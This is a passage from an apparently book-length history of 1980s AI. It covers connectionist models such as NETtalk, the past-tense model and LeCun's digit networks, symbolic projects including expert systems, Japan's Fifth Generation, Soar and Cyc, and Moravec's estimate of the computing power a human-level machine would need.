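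The better evidence for connectionism came from studying the network's weights and hidden units. Sejnowski and Rosenberg changed every weight by a random amount between -0.5 and 0.5 and found little effect on performance, although the average weight was only about 0.8 in size. They inferred that each weight needed about 4 bits of precision, or about 80,000 bits for the whole network. The dictionary took nearly 2,000,000 bits to store, so the network could not have memorised it word by word. They also trained three networks from different random starting weights. The final weights were completely different, but in all three networks the activity of the hidden units separated vowels from consonants and grouped the letters and sounds in much the same way.

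### The past-tense model

A network's ability to handle both rules and exceptions does not show that people do it the same way. Rumelhart and McClelland made a claim about people in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, a chapter of the 1986 *Parallel Distributed Processing* volumes. Their model had no hidden units, and they trained it with Rosenblatt's perceptron procedure rather than backpropagation. They added some randomness to whether each output unit switched on.

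Children learning English often say "came" and "went" correctly at first, then start saying "comed" and "goed", and later return to the correct forms. They also readily say "ricked" as the past tense of the invented verb "rick". Many psychologists concluded that children learn a rule, "add -ed", and for a while apply it too widely. Rumelhart and McClelland wanted to show that a network containing no such rule could go through the same stages.

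Words differ in length, but a network has a fixed number of inputs, so Rumelhart and McClelland coded each word as a set of overlapping triples of sounds. "Came" becomes start-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-end, where "a" stands for the vowel. With 35 phonemes there are 42,875 possible triples, and having an input unit and an output unit for each would have required about two billion connections. They therefore used triples of broader features, such as a vowel between two consonants of a certain type. There were 1,210 of these, which they still considered a large number for the computers available, and they cut it to 460. Connecting each of the 460 input units to each of the 460 output units gave the model 211,600 weights.

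Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the model on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, for 10 passes. They then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and made another 190 passes through all 420. Performance on the common irregular verbs immediately dropped. For about 20 passes the model favoured forms like "gived" over "gave", then slowly recovered. By the end it made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

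They explained the drop with a small network of eight inputs and eight outputs, which had to learn 17 pairs of patterns that followed a rule and one that broke it. Every pair used some of the same weights. In each pass, 17 sets of corrections pushed those weights towards the rule and only one pushed the other way, so the network soon applied the rule to the exception as well. Once the network got the regular pairs right, they produced few corrections, and the exception's corrections could build up. After 500 passes the network got nearly everything right.

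Rumelhart and McClelland tested the full model on 86 verbs it had never seen. It produced over 90% of their past-tense features correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Features are an easier standard than whole words, and the researchers also had the model assemble complete past tenses. For 48 of the 72 regular verbs, its only strong candidate was the correct form, and for another 12 it produced both the correct form and a wrong one. For six, including "jump" and "pump", it produced no strong candidate. Among the irregular verbs, it offered both "weeped" and "wept" for "weep", and "clinged" and "clung" for "cling". "Wept" and "clung" suggest that it had picked up patterns shared by small groups of irregular verbs, although it also gave "catched" and "digged".

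### Pinker and Prince's reply to the model

In 1988, Steven Pinker, a psychologist at MIT, and Alan Prince, a linguist at Brandeis, published *On Language and Connectionism*, a long analysis of the model. They called the model "a tour de force" because it made precise predictions that anyone could check, but they also listed eight criticisms. These included that the model could not represent certain words, could not learn many rules, could learn rules that no human language has, and failed at its own task of mastering the English past tense. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn published a broader attack on connectionism the same year.

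The first criticism arises because the model coded which triples a word contains but not how often or in what order they occur. The invented words "tata" and "tatata" both contain exactly the triples start-t-a, t-a-t, a-t-a and t-a-end, so the model coded them identically. The criticism about impossible rules arises because every input unit is connected to every output unit, and nothing in this arrangement favours the changes that languages make, such as adding an ending, over changes that they never make.

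Pinker and Prince also rejected the model's account of children's errors. The model started to produce "gived" just when Rumelhart and McClelland changed the training list from 80% irregular verbs to 80% regular ones. Rumelhart and McClelland had admitted that their schedule exaggerated the change, but pointed out that young children's vocabularies do grow suddenly. Their explanation therefore depends on whether the verbs a child knows shift towards regular ones at the right time and by enough, which a simulation cannot settle.

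The eight criticisms reflected a disagreement about what networks are for. Pinker and Prince distinguished "implementational connectionism", in which networks carry out symbolic rules, from "eliminative connectionism", in which networks replace rules and a rule is at best a rough description of what they do. They read Rumelhart and McClelland as eliminative connectionists. If the implementational view is right, a researcher could accept everything in the *Parallel Distributed Processing* volumes and still expect human-level AI to come from finding the right rules.

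Pinker and Prince attributed many of the model's failures to connectionist architecture in general. Their evidence is stronger against this particular model, since a network with hidden units and a better way of coding words need not share its faults. Connectionists replied by building such networks. Some used backpropagation to train three-layer networks on patterns that resembled English verbs, and varied the number of verbs of each kind and how often each occurred. McClelland still held that rules only approximate what speakers do. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) defended the original model, arguing that it did more than memorise because a single procedure produced both regular and irregular forms and extended to new verbs. They describe Pinker's later theory as holding that irregular verbs lie outside the system of rules and that people learn them by memorisation and association. That theory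 made regular verbs the main point of dispute.

Researchers were still arguing about it in 2025, when Kodner, Khalifa and colleagues wrote in *Evaluating learning trajectories of neural morphology acquisition models* that the apparent success of newer networks at inflecting words had revived the debate. Many critics no longer base their case on accuracy. In *Some Innate Characteristics of Neural Models of Morphological Inflection*, Payne and Kodner describe the objection that, however accurate networks become, they do not learn as children do. Children go through temporary setbacks, and they are much more likely to make an irregular verb regular than the reverse. A 2025 experiment with Spanish verbs found a similar gap between networks and adults. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, got more verb stems right than the human participants, but they preferred irregular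 forms where people preferred the natural ones.

In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to inflect invented words in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. A language's number of speakers predicted accuracy better than the complexity of its grammar did. A likely reason is that larger communities produce more training text. If so, the models can inflect new words, as Rumelhart and McClelland said networks could, but their accuracy depends heavily on how much text in a language they were trained on. Pinker and Prince's general claim that networks cannot master inflection has held up poorly, but whether children use rules, as they also claimed, is still an open question.

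### Handwritten postcodes

Digit recognition was the first of these tasks with a customer, the US Postal Service, which had to read handwritten zip codes. LeCun, Boser and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories trained a network on 7,291 images of digits from real mail, as they reported in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989). It got about 5% of the test digits wrong. Karpathy, in *Deep Neural Nets*, a blog post written 33 years later, calls this the earliest real-world application he knows of for a neural network trained end to end with backpropagation.

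The same group, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, described an improved network in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*. Its input is a digit scaled to 16 by 16 pixels, and it has ten output units, one for each digit. Each unit in the first hidden layer takes input from only a 5 by 5 patch of pixels. A detector for a feature such as a short vertical stroke is useful anywhere in the image, so the designers covered the image with a grid of 576 units that all share the same 26 weights (25 for the patch and one for the bias). Four such grids detect four different features. The next layer averages neighbouring units, which makes the exact position of a feature matter less, and two further layers repeat these two steps with more grids.

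Because many connections shared the same weight, a network with 98,442 connections had only 2,578 weights to learn. Le Cun and colleagues argued that a fully connected network powerful enough for the task would have far too many free weights to generalise correctly. They reached the final design by starting with four times as many free weights and removing those that mattered least.

The training set combined the 7,291 handwritten digits with 2,549 printed ones. After 30 passes, the network made errors on 1.1% of the training set and 3.4% of a test set of 2,007 handwritten and 700 printed digits. Every test error was on a handwritten digit, so the error rate on handwriting alone was about 4.6%, only slightly better than the earlier network's. For a post office, the more useful measure is the share of digits a machine must pass to a human sorter to keep errors among the rest down to 1%. For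 handwritten digits, that share was 9%, compared with about 12% for the earlier network. Le Cun and colleagues used the test set to choose the cut-offs for rejecting a digit, so the 9% is probably somewhat optimistic.

About half of the mistakes came from digits that Postal Service contractors had separated badly from their neighbours before the network received the image. Another quarter came from mislabelled data. The trained network ran on a signal-processing board in a PC with a camera and classified 10 to 12 digits a second. This was the strongest practical result for backpropagation up to 1989, but people had supplied much of the knowledge behind it. The designers built in the facts that useful features are local and can appear anywhere, and other people's programs found the postcode on the envelope and divided it into digits.

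### Size and training cost

| Network | Weights to learn | Training set | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past-tense model | 211,600 | 420 verbs | 260 hours |
| NETtalk, 80 hidden units | 18,629 | about 1,000 words | a few days |
| First digit network | 9,760 | 7,291 images | 3 days |
| Second digit network | 2,578 | 9,840 images | 3 days |

The past-tense model had the most weights although it had the simplest design, because every input unit was connected to every output unit.

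A common estimate in the 1980s was that the human brain had about 100 billion neurons with at least a thousand connections each, for a total of at least 10¹⁴ connections. That is about 500 million times as many as in the past-tense model, 5 billion times as many as in NETtalk, and a billion times as many as in the second digit network, counting its shared connections separately. Nobody knew whether one connection in a brain was equivalent to one weight in a network, so these ratios are only a rough guide to how far the networks were from human scale.

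Slow training left little room to close the gap. NETtalk's simulator ran on a VAX-11/780, a widely used minicomputer, and processed about two letters a second for a network of 10,000 weights. If the time rises in proportion to the number of weights, the standard network processed about one letter a second, and 55 passes through a thousand five-letter words would have taken a little over three days. Sejnowski and Rosenberg wrote that their computing resources limited them to small networks. They chose the seven-letter window partly for this reason, even though an 11-letter window gave better results.

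The digit network trained at about one image a second on a Sun SPARCstation 1, a newer desktop workstation. On the same assumption, a network with 10¹⁴ connections would have needed about 28 years for each image. Even testing could be slow. Rumelhart and McClelland's model took 28 hours of computer time to assemble whole words for the 86 test verbs, and they estimated that doing so throughout training would have taken more than three years. They reported their main results from a single long run.

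Long training times made it hard to find out whether larger networks would do better. With ten times the weights and ten times the examples, a three-day run would take about ten months. Researchers could compare only a narrow range of sizes, and the results were mixed. NETtalk improved steadily as Sejnowski and Rosenberg added hidden units, up to the largest number they tried. A version with two hidden layers of 80 units scored 80% on new words, against 77% for a version with a single layer of 120 units and about the same number of weights. But the digit network did better after its designers removed three quarters of its free weights.

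The results are compatible, since the best size for a network depends on how much data there is to train it, and a few thousand digits can't pin down many weights. But in 1989 a reader could reasonably have concluded from the digits that progress would come from clever design and small networks, or from NETtalk that it would come from size. Le Cun and colleagues reported that training on their large, real task had scaled far better than results on small artificial problems would suggest. They thought redundancy in real data helped explain why 30 passes were enough, when exclusive-or, with its four examples, had taken hundreds. They did not have the computers to check this at a much larger scale. When Karpathy repeated the first digit experiment on a modern laptop, training took about 90 seconds, compared with three days in 1989.

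## Forecasts that relied on expert systems and logic

In 1987, the year after the *Nature* paper on backpropagation, researchers who favoured explicit knowledge had far more working programs than connectionists did. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) credited their approach with "over a thousand profitable expert systems" in fields such as geology, manufacturing and finance. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford had pioneered these systems. Douglas Lenat ran Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense, at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Both thought a program's intelligence comes mainly from how much it knows. If so, building human-level AI is largely a matter of writing knowledge down, and one can estimate how many people and years that will take.

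### Knowledge instead of search

Lenat and Feigenbaum's best evidence was DENDRAL, a program that Feigenbaum and others at Stanford began in the 1960s. It worked out the structure of a molecule from its chemical formula and laboratory measurements. For the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, they reported how many candidate structures remained as the program used more kinds of knowledge:

| Knowledge added | Structures remaining |
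|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| Number of bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| Basic principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for nuclear magnetic resonance | 1 |

A computer would have to search about 43 million times as fast to match this by speed alone. The Stanford group instead asked chemists how they avoided the search and wrote down the answers. The example slightly overstates the benefit of knowledge, because the last step added evidence as well as rules. Its rules about nuclear magnetic resonance are useless without a measurement of the compound.

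Lenat and Feigenbaum drew from such cases what they called the Knowledge Principle, that a program performs a difficult task well mainly because it has specific knowledge about the subject. They estimated that 50 to 1,000 if-then rules are enough to make a program competent at many useful tasks, and that about as many again take it much of the way to an expert's level, after which more rules cover only rare cases. They also supposed that AI needed no new method of reasoning, because researchers already understood deduction, analogy and generalisation well enough and could write down strategies for choosing among them as further knowledge.

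Companies were willing to pay for programs built this way. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, had used a rule-based program called R1 since 1981. McCarthy (1983), reviewing *The Fifth Generation*, a book about Japan's plans for AI, agreed that expert systems were starting to produce results worth money. He also warned that AI publicity seemed to run in a seven-year cycle, in which every editor wants a story and then all of them suddenly lose interest.

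The market fell a few years later. Much of the software ran on Lisp machines, expensive computers specialised for AI programming, and from about 1987 customers switched to cheaper general-purpose workstations. Many companies that sold tools for building expert systems shrank or closed. Businesses kept using if-then rules inside ordinary software, usually without calling it AI. The fall was evidence against the view that expert systems would grow steadily into human-level AI, but Lenat and Feigenbaum had not expected that. They called the technology "just a local maximum", meaning that small changes would not improve it much but a different approach could do better.

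### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan had the largest programme that relied on explicit knowledge. Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984) described it to Americans as a challenge they had to answer in *The fifth generation*, a magazine version of their 1983 book. In October 1981 the Japanese government announced that it would spend about $450 million over ten years, and it expected industry to match or double that sum. The goal was to build computers for the 1990s that could converse in ordinary language, understand speech and pictures, learn, and make inferences and decisions.

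The Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) opened in Tokyo in April 1982. Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, gathered about forty researchers, all under 35, from eight companies and two national laboratories. When his hardware committee presented a two-year plan for a prototype, which its members already considered reckless, he angrily told them to finish it in eighteen months.

*Aim of the Project*, ICOT's statement of purpose, said that the core of the new computers would be logical inference over stored knowledge, and that their basic language would be a form of logic programming. In logic programming, a programmer states facts and rules as sentences of logic, such as "Ann is Beth's mother" and "a mother's mother is a grandmother", and the computer answers questions by deduction. ICOT planned to build machines in which many processors made these deductions in parallel.

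Feigenbaum and McCorduck gave no date for human-level AI, but they wrote of machine intelligence "faster, deeper, better than human intelligence" and thought that Japan might gain a decisive advantage from the technology by the mid-1990s. Reviewers repeated the ten-year schedule. Lehmann-Haupt (1983) wrote in *The Fifth Generation*, a New York Times review, that Japan meant to produce immensely powerful computers within a decade, and the Christian Science Monitor's reviewer, in *The great race*, expected machines capable of intelligent reasoning in the same time. In the magazine version, Feigenbaum and McCorduck promised computers that learn, but did not explain how, or mention neural networks.

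McCarthy's review made a more careful forecast. He had little doubt that ICOT would build parallel machines for logic programming, which he considered straightforward engineering. He doubted that it would reach its larger goals in ten years, because some of them, such as common-sense reasoning, depended on scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, he was told "no-one". He also advised the United States against copying the Apollo programme, because its engineers had known from the start roughly what they needed to build.

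The project ended much as McCarthy had predicted. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, put its cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and its staff at around 100 young engineers. The machines reached the planned speed range, at about 150 million logical inferences a second. ICOT's *R&D History* describes the project's parallel computer and operating system as the fastest symbol processing machine. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised ICOT for showing that logic could serve as a single, efficient framework for designing machines and software together, and for its large gains from parallel computing. Bibel worked on automated deduction, so he was a sympathetic judge, but also well qualified to assess the technical work.

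These achievements in computer architecture and programming fell well short of the conversing, learning computers originally announced, and few customers wanted a machine specialised for logic. Boston Global Forum's *Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* (2025) calls the project a commercial failure that contributed significantly to concurrent logic programming, in which a computer works on several parts of a logic program at once.

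### McCarthy's case for logic

McCarthy believed in logic at least as strongly as ICOT did, but he doubted ICOT's schedule because he knew how much of the logic was missing. In 1960 he had proposed a program called the advice taker, whose users would improve its behaviour by telling it things, without having to know how it worked inside. In 1988 he still considered the plan ambitious and far from being realised.

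In *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* (1988), McCarthy argues for logic on the grounds that a fact stated as a sentence has many uses, and the person who supplies it need not know what the program will do with it. In an ordinary program, the same fact is part of the instructions and serves one purpose. Adding anything new means changing the instructions, which McCarthy called "education by brain surgery".

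He ranked programs by how fully they use logic. The simplest contain no logical sentences, so people can only ascribe beliefs to them, as when someone says that a thermostat believes the room is too hot. Most expert systems store sentences but draw conclusions by special-purpose methods, which makes them fast but limits what they can express. Some programs use logical deduction, though they often generate many useless conclusions on the way to a useful one, and their facts hold only within a narrow subject. The goal was a store of general facts about the world that any program could use, but nobody had built one.

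One obstacle was the qualification problem. McCarthy's remedy was circumscription, a kind of nonmonotonic logic that assumes as few things as possible are abnormal. A program planning to cross a river by boat, for example, would assume that the only obstacles are those that follow from its facts. If a leak were added to those facts, the program would withdraw the conclusion that the boat can be used.

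Drew McDermott, an AI researcher who had lost confidence in the logical approach, devised a small problem that such methods got wrong. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a man named Fred. Under the rules, living people stay alive and loaded guns stay loaded unless something happens to them, and a shot from a loaded gun kills. Anyone reading this concludes that Fred dies, but the logic also permits a story in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, without explanation, and Fred survives. Each story contains one abnormal event, Fred's death in the first and the gun's unloading in the second, so a rule that only minimizes abnormal events can't choose between them.

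The logician Vladimir Lifschitz found a formalisation that gives the right answer, though McCarthy expected it to need further changes. If specialists needed years to get a story of three events right, nobody could set a date for completing a store of general facts about the world. McCarthy drew much the same conclusion, writing that human-level intelligence might take five years or five hundred.

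McCarthy did not discuss backpropagation or the new neural networks. He accepted that approaches "more closely tied to biology may succeed eventually", but added that most of those tried since the 1950s had dried up. He thought a program should improve by taking advice or from experience, and that either way it would first need a better language for expressing what it learned. He was also sceptical of replacing general rules with probabilities, because nobody had worked out which probabilistic statements a program should use. Logic was later combined with neural networks in systems where a network generates a candidate proof and a formal checker tests it.

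### Newell's Soar

Allen Newell wanted a single design for the whole mind. With John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, he published *SOAR: An Architecture for General Intelligence* in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in September 1987. Their program, Soar, treats every task as a search through possible situations and keeps its long-term knowledge as if-then rules. At each step, the rules propose actions and rank them. If they leave no clear choice, the program reaches an impasse and sets a new goal of resolving it.

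In a sliding-tile puzzle, for example, the rules might propose two moves without ranking either higher. Soar then looks ahead to see where each one leads. When it finds the better move, it stores a new rule that picks that move immediately in similar positions. Newell and his colleagues called this chunking. In the same way, a person reasons through a type of problem the first time and later recognises the answer.

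Newell presented Soar as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition in lectures at Harvard in 1987 and in his book *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990). He thought psychology had too many small theories of separate experiments, and hoped that one set of mechanisms could account for reaction times, memory, skill and problem solving. He was proposing a research programme and did not predict when it would succeed. If it did, symbolic AI would have a general design to fill with knowledge, which separate expert systems lacked.

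Soar learns by chunking, which means storing the results of its own problem solving, whereas NETtalk learned by adjusting weights to fit a large set of examples. Chunking can make a program faster at solving problems it could already solve, but it can't by itself supply facts about the world that the program lacks. Newell knew about connectionism, and in his theory a neural network could carry out Soar's rules, because he placed neural circuits on a timescale of about a hundredth of a second and a single decision in Soar at about a tenth. After Newell died in 1992, Laird and others continued to develop Soar and used it in the 1990s to control simulated aircraft in American military exercises, but psychologists did not adopt it as their common theory.

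### Why a program might need knowledge before it can learn

Lenat had tried building programs that would learn and collect knowledge themselves. The first, AM, started with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. Its successor, Eurisko, ran for several thousand hours of computer time in half a dozen subjects. Both made discoveries that surprised him, but both eventually stopped making progress. He had expected computing time to be the limit, but he concluded that the programs had started with too little knowledge to keep learning.

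One of Lenat and Feigenbaum's examples shows why this might be so: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader infers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) listed some of what the reader has to know already: people react only to events they are aware of, they have to be alive to be aware of anything, and news of famous people spreads, especially to their rivals. A program without these facts gets much less from the same text. Because writers leave out what they expect everyone to know, a program can't easily pick up common sense by reading until it already has a good deal of it.

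Lenat and Feigenbaum argued more generally that the fastest way for a program to gain knowledge depends on how much it already knows. People can type in facts at a fairly steady pace however little the program knows. Learning by reading is very slow at first and speeds up as the program's knowledge grows. Learning by discovery is slower still, but it is the only way to go beyond what humanity already knows. They concluded that the fastest plan was to enter knowledge by hand until reading became quicker, have the program read until it had caught up with human knowledge, and only then rely on discovery.

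Babies are an obvious counterexample, because they learn a great deal without anyone entering facts by hand. Lenat and Feigenbaum replied that evolution has given babies brains and senses suited to learning about the world. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens their plan, because it implies that a suitable starting structure can replace some explicit knowledge. A researcher might be able to build such a structure into a learning system, as Le Cun's group soon did on a small scale with its digit network. The failures of AM and Eurisko show that a program exploring from a few concepts can stop making discoveries, but they are weak evidence against learning from data, since neither program learned from a large collection of examples.

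Lenat and Feigenbaum dismissed connectionism in two short passages. They listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the wishes of researchers who want intelligence to have a simple, elegant basis, and replied that the world is not like that. They also treated connectionism as part of the fashion for parallel computers, and objected that most difficult tasks do not divide into parts that can be done in parallel. A million people could not find a cure for cancer in a fifth of a second, they wrote, because each experiment takes months and its results determine the next. This is a sound objection to expecting too much from parallel hardware, but it does not address the connectionists' main claim that networks could learn useful representations from examples. Lenat and Feigenbaum did not discuss backpropagation or any other method of training a network.

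### Cyc's timetable

Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to carry out the hand-entry phase. His team worked through a one-volume encyclopedia, looking mainly for knowledge that the articles left unstated. An article on coke, the fuel, mentions that people use it to extract metal from ore. The team entered that fact and added that half a piece of coke is still a piece of coke, and that nobody would run such a process unless the metal were worth more than the ore and the coke. They stored each concept as a frame, a record with slots for its properties and its relations to other concepts.

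Lenat and colleagues estimated the labour from the size of the encyclopedia. It had about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long, and a worker could enter about one paragraph a day. That comes to 30,000 working days, or 150 person-years at 200 days a year, and they planned to finish in roughly a decade. In the autumn of 1985 the average article still required dozens of new common-sense frames. The estimate depended heavily on their guess that the rate would settle at about one new frame for every ten articles once they had entered a few thousand articles. The encyclopedia would need 720,000 new frames at two dozen per article, but only 3,000 at one for every ten articles.

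They named machine learning, automatic programming and natural language understanding, but not neural networks, as attractive alternatives that had failed to scale up for lack of real-world knowledge.

By 1987, Lenat and Feigenbaum expected the hand-entry phase to need fewer than a million frames, 200 person-years, $50 million and about a decade. They supported the million-frame figure with three estimates. The encyclopedia had 30,000 articles, each needing about 30 frames. A Japanese dictionary project planned to cover 200,000 words, with a frame for each word in each of a few languages. Marvin Minsky supposed that a person stores four lasting memories an hour, or 800,000 over the roughly 200,000 hours from birth to age 21. The estimates agree fairly well, but each multiplies a known quantity by a guess. Lenat and Feigenbaum knew that counting the brain's connections gives a far larger number,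 usually put at 10¹⁴, which is about a hundred million times their figure. They set this aside because nobody knew how the connections store memories.

They allowed about another decade for learning by reading, after which they expected "a system with human-level breadth and depth of knowledge". Counting two decades from Cyc's start in 1984 gives 2004, and counting from the paper gives 2007, although they also thought they might complete the programme before 2000. They called the evidence for the Knowledge Principle overwhelming, the basis for the sequence of phases moderate, and the evidence for finishing within the century only suggestive.

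### What became of Cyc

The hand-entry phase went roughly to plan at first. In *CYC*, a report on the first five years, Lenat and Guha (1990) argued that the project might conclude within another five. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, wrote that the team had spent about 100 person-years, defined about 100,000 general concepts and written about a million common-sense axioms by hand. If an axiom counts as a frame, Cyc had reached its target of a million frames with half the expected labour. But a frame was a record for a whole concept, and Cyc had only a tenth of a million of those. Lenat and Feigenbaum had thought a program would need between 20% and 50% of the million frames.

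The reading phase did not follow. At the end of 1994 Lenat moved the project into a company, Cycorp, which kept adding knowledge largely by hand until his death in 2023. In *Cyc*, a critical history, Liu gives the project's totals as 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years.

| | Forecast in 1987 | Lenat's report, 1995 | Liu's totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge entered | under 1 million frames | 100,000 concepts, 1 million axioms | 30 million rules |
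| Person-years | 200 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Cost | $50 million | not given | $200 million |
| Years of work | about 10 | 11 | about 40 |

Yuxi Liu concludes that there is still no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence, and says Cycorp's secrecy made matters worse. Tsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, quotes Liu as saying that the breakthrough Lenat repeatedly predicted never came. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos was harsher while Lenat was alive. His popular book on machine learning mentioned Cyc once, as "the most notorious failure in the history of AI", according to *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016).

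Cyc found paying users. In 2016 it was helping to select patients and could give a chain of logical reasons for each choice. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) also describes a possible case of insider dealing that Cyc detected from an old organisational chart. The chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit together know each other. Lenat had set out to collect unstated facts of this kind, and anyone could check the reasoning step by step.

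Lenat's defenders value his attempt as well as what it produced. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued for combining symbolic AI with neural networks, credits him in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023* with being the first person to try really hard to make symbolic AI work. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) wonders whether AM's rules of thumb might still help predict which theorems mathematicians will find interesting, a problem that remains unsolved.

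Cyc's uses support the modest claim that hand-written common sense can make a program less brittle. They do not support the forecast, which depended on Cyc reaching a point where it could learn mostly for itself. Lenat and Feigenbaum had insisted that AI researchers test their ideas by building large systems that could prove them wrong. Cyc received ten times the labour they had asked for and still could not learn mostly for itself, which is strong evidence against their estimate of how much knowledge it would need. It is weaker evidence that no amount would be enough, since the threshold may be higher than they estimated.

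## Forecasts that relied on computing power or a general theory

Lenat and Feigenbaum predicted when human-level AI would arrive by estimating how long people would need to write down common sense. Hans Moravec, who built mobile robots at Carnegie Mellon University, thought that AI lacked computing power, and he worked out when enough of it would become affordable. Ray Solomonoff, an independent researcher who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that gave the field its name, thought that AI lacked a general theory of problem solving. Neither Moravec nor Solomonoff had to choose between neural networks and written rules to make his forecast.

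### Moravec's case that computers were too slow

As a student at Stanford in the 1970s, Moravec disagreed with McCarthy, who headed the AI laboratory there. McCarthy held that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and lacked only the right programs. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy joked that the missing theory would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

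Moravec drew the opposite conclusion from computer vision. A camera image reached the computer as about a million numbers. He explained in the preface to his 1998 book (*Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*) that the laboratory's computer took seconds to go through all the numbers once, minutes to find a few simple patterns, and hours to fully match the views from two eyes. A person's visual system does far more every tenth of a second. The Stanford Cart, a robot he worked on, moved a metre at a time and computed for about 15 minutes before each move. In *Robots That Rove* (1984), he wrote that it took about five hours to cross a large room.

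Reasoning programs did much better on similar machines. Moravec's essay *The Universal Robot* compares their performance to that of college freshmen, while the best programs for controlling a camera and a robot arm took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) explained that perception and movement had been perfected over hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while abstract reasoning had been evolving for far less time. On this view, early AI had succeeded at the tasks that need the least computation.

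Moravec therefore wanted to build intelligence from the bottom up, starting with robots that could see and move. In 1984 he had pointed out that octopuses and vertebrates, which both lead mobile lives, developed large brains independently, while plants and clams stay in one place and don't need large brains. A moving robot constantly meets situations its programmers did not foresee, so he thought mobile robots were the most likely route to common sense and to learning from experience.

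The programs Moravec had in mind were still largely hand-written. In one example, a robot goes to fetch a cup from behind the third door in a corridor. Because of posters and poor light, it misses a door, miscounts and heads for a stairwell. A separate program that watches for drops gains priority as the evidence for a cliff grows, then takes control and backs the robot away. *Mind Children* continues the story with a robot that knocks forever on a closed door. In a passage that biblio-excerptise's *Mind Children* reproduces, Moravec proposes a module that detects repetition and sends a weak pain signal each time, so that the robot gradually stops knocking and in effect learns to be bored. This simple form of learning from reward and punishment does not require a neural network.

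He still saw a use for reasoning programs. He expected researchers working up from perception to meet those working down from logic, and fully intelligent machines to come from joining the two approaches. His clearest judgment on neural networks came six years after the book, in his review *Thinking Nets*. He granted that networks trained on millions of past transactions had beaten expert systems at detecting credit card fraud. But he considered both methods general-purpose tools that often did worse than a method designed for the problem, and he thought it highly improbable that anyone would build a fully intelligent machine with either one alone. He expected programmers to leave more and more of the details to automatic learning of all kinds as programs grew.

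The review does not mention backpropagation. It credits Hopfield with showing how to train three-layer networks, although Hopfield's network had no hidden units. Moravec followed connectionism from a distance, and his forecast did not depend on it.

### From the retina to ten trillion operations a second

To estimate how much computing power a human-level machine would need, Moravec looked for a part of the nervous system whose job a computer could already do. He chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs performed similar operations. He compared what the retina and the programs accomplish and did not try to simulate individual neurons.

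Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, sets out the steps. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each of which reports whether a small patch of the image contains an edge or a movement. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina appears to process about ten images a second. Matching it therefore takes

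1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 1 billion instructions a second

In the 1988 book, Moravec arrived at the same figure, roughly the speed of a Cray-2, one of the fastest supercomputers of the time. He multiplied it by 10,000 to scale up from the retina to the whole brain and got 10 trillion (10¹³) operations a second.

The multiplication is the weakest step. Moravec recalled in 2004 that he had scaled up by the number of neurons. His 1998 essay puts the retina at about 100 million neurons and the brain at about 100 billion. That ratio of 1,000 would give an estimate of 1 trillion operations a second. In the same essay he instead scales by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and the ratio of 100,000 gives 100 trillion. The figure in *Mind Children* lies midway between the two on a logarithmic scale. The computer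 scientist Ralph Merkle made a similar calculation in *Brain limits*, using ratios of 100 to 10,000, and also got between 1 trillion and 100 trillion.

Any such estimate assumes that programs can imitate the rest of the brain as efficiently as they imitate the retina. Moravec's figure of 10¹³ operations a second allows only 100 operations a second for each of 100 billion neurons. That can be enough if a program has a shorter way to compute the combined effect of thousands of neurons, as vision programs do when they detect edges. Nobody knew whether such shortcuts existed for planning or language. If a machine had to update each of the brain's 10¹⁴ or more connections ten times a second, it would need at least 10¹⁵ operations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

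### The cost trend

Moravec next plotted how much computation a given sum of money had bought since the start of the century. To compare machines with different instructions, he borrowed a measure from information theory, in which less predictable messages carry more information, and treated each instruction as a message. By this measure, a program that only adds one to the same memory location a million times a second does almost no useful work, because anyone can predict what the location will contain.

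The computing power that a given sum could buy rose about a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, doubling every two years. *Mind Children* concluded that if this improvement continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10 trillion operations a second before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. The personal computer costs one ten-thousandth as much as the supercomputer. At one doubling every two years, that drop in price takes about 27 years, so a $1,000 machine in 2030 implies a $10 million machine in about 2003.

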